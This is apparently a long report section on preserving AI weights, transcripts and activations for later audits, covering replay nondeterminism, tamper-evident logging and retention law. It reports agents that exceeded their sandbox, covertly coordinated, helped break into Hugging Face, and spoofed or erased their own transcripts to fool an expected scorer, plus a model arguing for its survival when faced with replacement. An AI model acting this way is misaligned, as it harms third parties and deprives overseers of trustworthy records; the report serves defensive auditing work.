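The log also has to record which tokens were still in the model's context at each step. Kahn describes a technique, Prefix Sliding, that keeps the initial prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of those in between. An auditor who replayed a later step with the full text would give the model information it no longer had at that point. The archive should keep the discarded tokens, since they may be revealing, and record when each one left the context.

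### Why identical inputs can give different numbers

Even with all of this, a replay may not produce exactly the same activations. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

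AI chips work with more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time and can split the work in many ways. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to server load, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch while a user's answer still depends on which batch the request lands in. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

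Rounding has larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can change which one runs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which one program generated answers to 2,048 maths problems and another processed the same text using the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. An auditor who replays an old transcript with newer software may face a similar problem.

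When the researchers recorded which experts the first program chose and made the second program use the same ones, the gap between the two programs' predictions halved and came close to the gap for a model without experts. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that using this method to train a small model stopped the programs from choosing different experts but left other numerical differences.

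The routing record is much smaller than the activations. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models, stores one 32-bit number for each chosen expert in each layer. If the illustrative model used 8 experts per layer, its routing record would take 100 × 8 × 4 = 3,200 bytes per token, about a thousandth the size of the activations. The record for a million-token transcript would take 3.2 GB. Storing the records for a million such transcripts would cost $320,000 a year, so a developer might compress them or keep them only for some runs.

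### Making inference repeatable

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the small model Qwen3-8B and got bit-for-bit identical outputs in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this initially added about 61.5% overhead, which the team behind the inference software SGLang later cut to about 34%.

Estimates of how much repeatable inference slows a system vary because researchers measure different things. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable routines for multiplying matrices, which are only part of a working system, keep 95% to 98% of the standard speed on one generation of Nvidia chips. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling eleven requests at once. One needed a repeatable answer, which forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests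 this may be why companies mostly use repeatable inference for debugging and verification. Its own method checks the output afterwards and redoes any part that differs, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many users ask for repeatability.

*Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier results can also change what reaches the chip. Archives have the further problem that the original chips will eventually wear out. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by making the order of additions independent of the type of chip. The design gives the same results for all batch sizes from 1 to 64, as long as each chip follows the standard rules for arithmetic. A replay that processes thousands of tokens at once falls outside that range, so an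 auditor who needs identical bits might have to replay the transcript more slowly.

Most audits probably don't need bit-identical activations. A tool that looks for a strong, persistent pattern in the activations should tolerate small rounding differences, but a tool that depends on the output of a particular expert might not. Developers could reasonably save the routing choices, accept some error, and use repeatable inference only for the runs that matter most.

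### Checking a transcript against its weights

Before auditors interpret a replay, they need to know that they have the right model. They can test this by checking whether the stored weights would have produced the stored text.

A model gives every possible next token a score. In the most common method of choosing one, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the noise from a number called the seed. If the developer saved the seed, an auditor can regenerate the same noise, add it to the scores from the replay and check whether the same token comes out highest. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that when one didn't, there were usually only two or three alternatives. With this method, they could distinguish the original model from a copy with cruder, 4-bit weights almost without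 error after 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the original run and the replay used different chips, because the ordinary numerical differences were larger.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a similar check to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's outputs. The check replays the whole text in a single pass and counts the mismatched tokens. A developer could run it on a few transcripts when archiving a model, which would show whether somebody had saved the wrong checkpoint or forgotten an adapter.

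Without the seed, an auditor can compare the activations with a short fingerprint saved during the original run. Fingerprints take only 5 to 20 bytes per token, but they are weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues explain that somebody could write any text, run it through the model and save a matching fingerprint, which would show that the model can process the text but not that the model wrote it. Even the seed check would not detect a forged tool result, because tool results are inputs that the model did not choose.

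Cryptographic proofs could give much stronger assurance about the calculation. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a model's answer came from particular weights, bit for bit. A checker can reject the proof early if it belongs to different weights. Such proofs have been very slow to make. An older system cited by Karvonen and colleagues needed about 2,600 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a million-token transcript would take over eighty years.

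### When replay falls short

Some experimental systems update their own weights while they work on a task, so the weights at the end of a run differ from those that produced its first token. Redwood Research considers such systems in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which proposes a way to measure how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. To preserve such a run, an archive would need the starting weights and either every update or enough information to recompute the updates in order. The same problem already arises in ordinary training. Ma and colleagues mention that models are commonly updated while they are still writing some of their longer answers, so a single answer may come from several versions of the weights.

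**State missing from the transcript.** *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that takes in the previous token and the final-layer numbers computed for it. The model can therefore carry forward information that never appears in the transcript. An auditor with the tokens and weights can still recompute these numbers, but not exactly in one pass, because each token's numbers depend on the previous token's. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that two or three passes over the whole text give a close approximation. Saving the final-layer numbers for each token would remove the need to recompute them. This would take about 33 GB per million tokens in the illustrative model, a hundredth of the space needed for the full activations.

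Replay can't recover numbers that came from outside the run. Redwood Research considers agents that store memories or communicate with one another in a form people can't read. If nobody saves those memories or messages, auditors are missing part of the input and can't recompute it.

If a developer deletes a checkpoint from partway through training, nobody can reconstruct it from the final weights. Training the model again from the start would cost as much as the first time and might produce a different model. If a transcript from early in training shows the model discussing how to game its tests, auditors need the checkpoint from that period to investigate that behavior.

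### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, sends each token through some of its layers several times before producing any output. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that sends each token through all 22 of its layers twice.

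OpenAI did not confirm the design. According to Kahn, its researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki said Astra's computational depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka, writing in the week after the release, thought Astra very likely uses loops but noted that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He doubts that looping explains why Astra is harder to monitor. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers greater depth a plausible contributor.

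If the report is right, an auditor could still replay Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post that reviews the evidence, explains that looping repeats the work on a single token and passes no extra hidden state to the next one, so the text and weights would still determine the activations. But the archive would have to record the number of loops, because it could vary. Greenblatt warned that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up, and some looped models vary the number by token. Storing the activations would also take more room, since each extra pass would produce its own.

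Looping increases the amount of computation that leaves no readable trace. Redwood Research measures this by the longest chain of calculation steps that doesn't pass through text. Its formula gives about 9,300 steps for the illustrative model at a million tokens, and running all the layers twice would double that. If the model carried hidden state from token to token throughout a million-token run, the chain could be a million times as long. Reports about Astra describe looping but not carrying hidden state between tokens. According to Kahn, safety researchers worry most that other companies will follow OpenAI and go further.

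### Which activations to save

Storing a small sample of activations would cover most of the cases in which replay is inadequate. A workable rule is:

1. Pick one transcript in 10,000 at random and save the activations from every tenth layer during the run. The model should have no way of knowing which runs are in the sample. For the million transcripts above, this comes to 33 TB, or $3,300 a year.
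2. When a monitor flags a run or something goes wrong, replay it immediately and save all the activations. The originals will usually have gone by then, but the same chips and software will still be available.
3. Always save hidden state that came from another run or another agent.
4. Before retiring a type of chip or an inference program, replay the random sample on its replacement and record how far the results differ.

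The random sample lets auditors measure how accurate their replays are. If replays in 2030 differ from the saved activations by a small, consistent amount, auditors can allow for that difference when they examine other transcripts.

### A minimum archive

Records of training can reveal problems that nobody would find in a finished model. Developers try not to grade a model's chain of thought during training, because this could teach the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI built a system to detect such grading, ran it over previous training runs and found accidental cases. It could do this retrospective audit because it still had the records. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case that the effects were probably minor, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three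 of its models.

Research prototypes, the experimental models that a developer doesn't release, are also worth keeping. Some write code or generate training data for later models, so their flaws could spread. Researchers also train some prototypes to have a known fault. Future auditors could test a new tool on one of these first, to see whether it finds the fault.

For the illustrative model, the final weights, 100 checkpoints, training text, transcripts and random activation sample come to about 360 TB, or $36,000 a year for one copy. A minimum archive would contain:

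- the final weights of every deployed model, at the precision the developer used, with any adapters
- the tokenizer, inference code and settings, with a few test inputs and their correct outputs to show that a restored copy works
- transcripts as token numbers, including the full chain of thought, system prompts, tool results, images and seeds, with a note of which version of the weights produced each part
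- memories and any other state that passed between runs or agents
- intermediate checkpoints at regular intervals, and from before and after each major change in the training method
- the training data, or at least a list of its sources, along with the reward code and the scored transcripts from training
- the weights of research prototypes, with notes on how each one was trained and what it was used for
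- activations chosen by the rule above, with routing records for the same runs

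## Keeping records complete and safe from tampering

An archive can contain every item on that list and still mislead an auditor if entries are missing or false. Both problems arose in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents spent days working out how to falsify their own transcripts, and outside investigators had to reconstruct the attack largely from those transcripts. The main account of their findings is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research.

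### The attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

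OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they all installed software from the same internal package repository. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and from 11 July about 700 agents helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without its usual cyber safeguards.

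OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when an alert led its responders to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 19 July another alert revealed suspicious activity, and the next day OpenAI connected it with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

### Why the agents falsified their transcripts

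Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. They were trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

This mistake also helped cause the attack. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it tagged 97 of them as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. At least 20% of all the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% under a looser definition. Agents that had already seen a generated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcript.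 They wanted to erase existing parts of the transcript, while others only needed to falsify what came next.

Expecting an audit can therefore lead a model to hide things. The evidence is strongest for audits that affect the model's score, because Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding things from people. The agents also didn't alter their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard the possibility of scorers reading them.

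An audit years later that doesn't affect a model's score might not give the model the same reason to cheat, though a model with long-term aims would have more reason to care about the audit. Keeping the audit secret from models would be hard, since these agents got their idea of the scorer from a published paper.

### How the investigators got their records

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They had 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to post. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

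OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, but most of these agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

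For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, supplying the period's 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts that contained the message board's address. From these transcripts, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, they probably would not have known that their main source contained false entries.

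### False, missing and undated entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contained spoofed records. The agents had interfered with the system that carried out their commands, so the transcript could show one command while the machine ran another, or show output that the command never produced. All the cases found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no agent that had used spoofing on a large scale or for a further goal.

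The researchers may have missed some cases of spoofing. Their automated search overlooked several, including one by the agent that had set up the message board, and a careful forgery would be harder to spot than a test. However, an agent had to take steps that were visible in its transcript before it could spoof anything, so an auditor who finds those steps knows which part of the transcript to distrust.

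OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with this finding. It states that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, yet the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false output. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published their own.

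Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it.

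Some of the gaps came from resets. An agent works inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment. When a container failed, it sometimes returned to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Other transcripts seem to have stopped too early. In one case, a background program an agent had started was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

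A gap of less than 10% would matter little if it were random, but some agents tried to trigger resets to erase the moment they had seen a flag. The investigators saw no sign that any of them succeeded by 13 July, but they note that they might have missed a success because the reset would have erased the evidence.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time. When they tested this method on times they already knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors that large can make it impossible to tell which agent copied an idea from which. One transcript appeared to show spoofing before the message board existed,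 which the investigators think was probably a timing error, a transcript in the wrong order or a false alarm.

The investigators also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test, for example, whether the model would still falsify its transcripts if told that no scorer would read them.

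### Whether the rebuild destroyed evidence

Agents had been leaving messages in the repository since May. On 4 July their heavy use crashed it, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI switched to a rebuilt repository on 6 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the switch erased all the earlier messages. The researchers were supposed to cover the period starting on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before the switch.

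OpenAI's report adds that responders preserved the old repository's storage when they took it offline. It dates the first file agents wrote there to 20 April and quotes a message from 12 May, so at least some records of the old board survive. The rebuild seems to have cleared the live board without destroying the stored copy, but the outside investigators did not get to study the old messages.

OpenAI also audited other old records, searching millions of past runs, including their chains of thought, for behaviour like that seen in the attack. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that agents' unauthorised messages had become more serious as training went on, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common. OpenAI could have looked for these trends during training, but it measured them only after the attack.

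The copy of the new message board is less certain evidence because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made it, agents had gained administrator control of the system that ran the repository. The investigators had seen agents try and fail to delete messages. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

### Relying on a model that took part

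Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only part of it. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second Sol agent asked to review the case suggested that the write-up had, if anything, overstated the problem.

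The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they say they cannot rule out that Sol misled them. Copies of Sol had joined the attack, and reading about agents that helped one another may have made it more inclined to do the same. So nobody could be sure that this audit met Venona's condition that the adversary must not control the readers. An auditor could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to models from several developers and having people read a random sample in full, though models trained in similar ways might share blind spots.

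### Objections to OpenAI's terms

OpenAI had a lot of control over an investigation into its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods leave out the earlier message boards in training and the agents' later hack of OpenAI's own systems.

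The agreement listed seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited the investigators to thirty quotations from the chains of thought, although their private report contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also withheld details such as how often containers reset. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

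They do say that the report notes every removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions, and they praise the company for sharing so much. They accepted no payment apart from the credits. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an outside reader cannot check most of them without the transcripts.

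### Logging beyond the agent's reach

Better record-keeping could have prevented several of these problems. The first step is to record each run somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI already did this to some extent. Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but a separate system recorded the transcripts, so the edits didn't affect them.

An archive should extend this protection with a recorder on a separate machine that accepts new entries but cannot change or delete old ones. The recorder would receive each entry immediately, so resetting the container couldn't roll back the log. It would number the entries to make gaps visible and add the time from its own clock.

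This would not stop spoofing. If an agent controls the software that reports a command's result, it can report a false result, which the recorder will store accurately. Developers therefore need a second record from a different place. The model's server can log the command the model wrote, while the network equipment logs the data that left the building. If the transcript shows a harmless calculation and the network log shows a large upload to Hugging Face at the same moment, the auditor knows something is wrong.

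Agreement between the two logs is good evidence only if the agent controlled neither. OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers into the host virtual machines, and later gained control of a whole cluster. At least one recorder should therefore share no passwords with the systems that run agents, and those systems should be unable to log in to it.

### Hash chains

The next step is to make later changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint using the hash functions in standard use.

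In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

fingerprint n = H(fingerprint n − 1, entry n)

As a toy example, suppose each entry is a number and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and somebody later changes the second entry from 385 to 386.

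| Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 385 | 269 | 386 | 270 |
| 256 | 139 | 256 | 146 |

The third entry is the same in both logs, but its fingerprint has changed. Anyone who kept the number 139 can tell that somebody altered the log. With this toy function, a forger could hide the change by also replacing the third entry with 249, which brings the final fingerprint back to 139. A real hash function makes it infeasible to find such a replacement.

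If an auditor trusts the final fingerprint, the chain proves that nobody has changed, removed, inserted or reordered its entries. Without a trusted fingerprint it proves very little, because a forger who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. Somebody could also cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter, valid chain. The recorder should therefore end every run with a closing entry, so that an auditor can recognise a transcript that stops too soon.

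### Published fingerprints

The developer can make the final fingerprint trustworthy by giving copies to organizations it doesn't control, such as a regulator and several rival companies, or by printing it in a newspaper. If the developer or an agent later rewrites the log, the new fingerprint won't match those copies. Sharing the fingerprint doesn't reveal the transcripts, because nobody can work backwards from it to the text. Someone could still guess a short text and check whether its fingerprint matches, but the developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint.

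A structure called a Merkle tree lets one fingerprint cover a million transcripts. The developer calculates a fingerprint for each transcript, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. To prove later that a particular transcript was in the set, the developer shows the auditor the transcript and the 20 neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one. Those 20 fingerprints take up only 640 bytes.

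In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not rule out that agents edited old transcripts after 13 July, when the agents got further into OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its transcripts at the end of that day, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed them since.

A published fingerprint proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. It can't prove that the file was accurate when it was written or that the developer included every transcript. An auditor could look for missing transcripts by comparing the number of transcripts with a separate count of runs, such as one from the system that assigns computing time.

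The same limit applies to weights. A developer could register the fingerprint of one model and deploy another. To catch this, an auditor could replay some transcripts through the registered weights, using the seed check that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The auditor would also need to compare the visible answers with copies that customers had kept, and customers rather than the developer would need to choose which conversations to compare. This wouldn't work for a model without customers, such as the research model that led the attack.

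### Independent copies

A fingerprint can show that somebody has damaged a file, but restoring the file requires another copy. If each of three copies has a 5% chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. If one administrator can delete all three, the extra copies give little protection against that person, or against an agent that steals the administrator's password. An archive therefore needs copies under separate control, with at least one offline. Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

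Records that someone else made independently are even more useful, because they can expose a false log. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. Hugging Face said it cut off the intruders on 13 July, which matches what the investigators found in the transcripts.

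Comparing copies of a single log won't reveal an entry that was false in the original, because every copy will contain it.

### Proofs of retrievability

An auditor also needs to know that a company still has the files it promised to keep. Downloading a 2 TB model every month to check would be slow, and the company might refuse to let the weights leave its premises. A proof of retrievability lets the auditor check by exchanging only a small amount of data with the company. The proofs of retention proposed for reassuring AIs would need a similar method.

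One way to do it is as follows:

1. The company adds redundant data to the encrypted file, using an error-correcting code, so that it can rebuild the whole file even if 1% of it is lost.
2. It divides the result into blocks of about 4 KB, builds a Merkle tree from them and publishes the final fingerprint.
3. At each check, the auditor chooses 460 blocks at random and asks for them.
4. The company sends those blocks with the neighbouring fingerprints, and the auditor checks them against the published one.

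If a fraction f of the blocks is missing and the auditor requests c blocks at random, the chance of detecting the loss is 1 − (1 − f)^c. With 1% missing and 460 requests, this is 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%, and the company has to send only about 2 MB. If less than 1% is missing, the auditor may not notice, but the company can repair the file with an error-correcting code. The code has to be arranged so that the company can't make the file unrecoverable by deleting a few carefully chosen blocks.

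The auditor must choose new blocks for each check, because a company that knew the choice in advance could keep only those blocks. Passing a check shows that the company could produce the file that day. It doesn't show how many copies exist, because the company could fetch the blocks from a single copy held elsewhere. The company could also delete the file after the check.

This test also doesn't show that anyone can use the file. The company might have lost the encryption key or the inference code, or might refuse to let auditors run the model. OpenAI says it has kept the research model's checkpoints in restricted storage. If so, the company could pass the test even though the investigators were unable to query the model.

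## Who keeps the archive, for how long, and when to delete a model

The company that trains a model usually decides whether anyone will be able to examine it in ten years. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require the company to keep the weights, while privacy law and customer contracts often require it to delete transcripts. Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has publicly made a general promise to keep its models, but the promise leaves out much of what an auditor would need.

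### Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all the models it has released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and stores the interview with the weights.

One of Anthropic's four reasons for preserving weights directly concerns safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will give them less reason to behave this way. The case for keeping weights doesn't depend on accepting this argument, or on AI welfare. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight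 Preservation* quotes Willison as entirely in favour of archiving weights, although he dismisses the idea that models have morally relevant preferences.

Storing a model is much cheaper than serving it, because the cost of serving rises roughly in line with the number of models offered. Anthropic therefore retires models quickly. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it fourteen months later, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail, so an outside researcher with a new question about one needs Anthropic's help.

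Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it and researchers can apply for API access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, in response to a request in its retirement interview for somewhere to share its reflections. The company makes no such commitment for other models. Outsiders can use this access to test how Opus 3 behaves, but not to examine its weights or activations.

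The retirement interviews are weak evidence about whether a model has hidden aims. Anthropic acknowledges that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. Mowshowitz quotes users who find recent Claude models more reserved with Anthropic's staff and who want outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. A model with hidden aims would have even more reason to be careful about what it said.

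### What the promise leaves out

Anthropic's promise covers unreleased models only if their internal use is "significant", a word the company doesn't define, so research prototypes may fall outside it. An experimental model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The promise also doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints or the transcripts of ordinary use, so Anthropic could fulfill it and still leave auditors with only the final weights and an interview.

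Customised models are another gap. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* notes that when a company retires a model, the versions customers have adapted from it tend to disappear too. A customer's extra training could introduce a fault that the original model lacks, and an auditor could investigate it only if somebody had kept the adapter.

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If the company went bankrupt, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer might not consider itself bound by the promise. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could also commit to having someone else take over the weights until it is safe to release them.

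### Other developers

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had gone beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's nearest thing to a promise is a farewell to GPT-4 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that year. The news site LatestLY reported that he said the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The post covers only one model and doesn't specify who may examine it.

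OpenAI's published rules give customers at least six months' notice before it retires most models, although previews may get as little as two weeks. In a post on the company's forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user asks it to publish a policy on what happens to the weights afterwards, but no such policy has come to light. Google Cloud says that customers can't use a Gemini model after its retirement date, and no public commitment by Google to keep the weights has come to light either. In a forum post, *Proposal*, an independent developer in the Netherlands asked Google to release the Gemini 2.5 weights under a research and preservation licence when it retired the models.

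These companies may still be keeping their old models. Storage is cheap, and OpenAI has kept even the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. But a company that has made no public commitment can delete a model without breaking a promise or telling anyone.

Meta and xAI have published the weights of some of their models. Tom's Guide notes that no company can switch off a model like Meta's Llama, because copies exist on Hugging Face and on users' machines. These copies could be useful to auditors, but they usually come without the training records, intermediate checkpoints or transcripts. Anthropic is the only company Tom's Guide mentions as having promised to keep the weights of models that aren't published.

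### What the law makes companies keep

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that supply or use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

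The logs may contain much less than a transcript. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported.

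A separate, voluntary code covers the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks the companies that sign it to keep two sets of documents:

- For at least five years, their documentation of serious incidents, including an analysis of the cause and of the inputs and outputs involved.
- For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, descriptions of its architecture, its evaluations and the safety measures around it.

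OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. These duties concern documents about a model. An incident report has to describe what material exists about the model's role in the incident, but the retention rules don't require the company to keep the model's weights or full transcripts, so a company could have ten years of paperwork on a model it had deleted. Incident files also exist only for incidents that somebody noticed, so they are least useful for finding the hidden misalignment that an archive is meant to reveal.

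California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A developer that removes sensitive details from a document it must publish has to keep those details for five years. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have gone further by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. New York then amended the act to follow California's more closely, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither California's law nor the 2025 New York bill required developers to keep the weights, without which nobody can repeat a test on the same model.

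### What privacy law and contracts make companies delete

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep identifiable personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The possibility that a future tool might find something is too vague a purpose to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

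The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and for archiving in the public interest, if the archive has safeguards such as removing names. The archiving exception is mainly for bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, so an AI company would probably have to rely on the research exception. Old weights may fall under the GDPR too, because models can memorise personal details from their training data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

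A US copyright case shows that a large developer can keep its transcripts, but also that other people may obtain them for purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and the other plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

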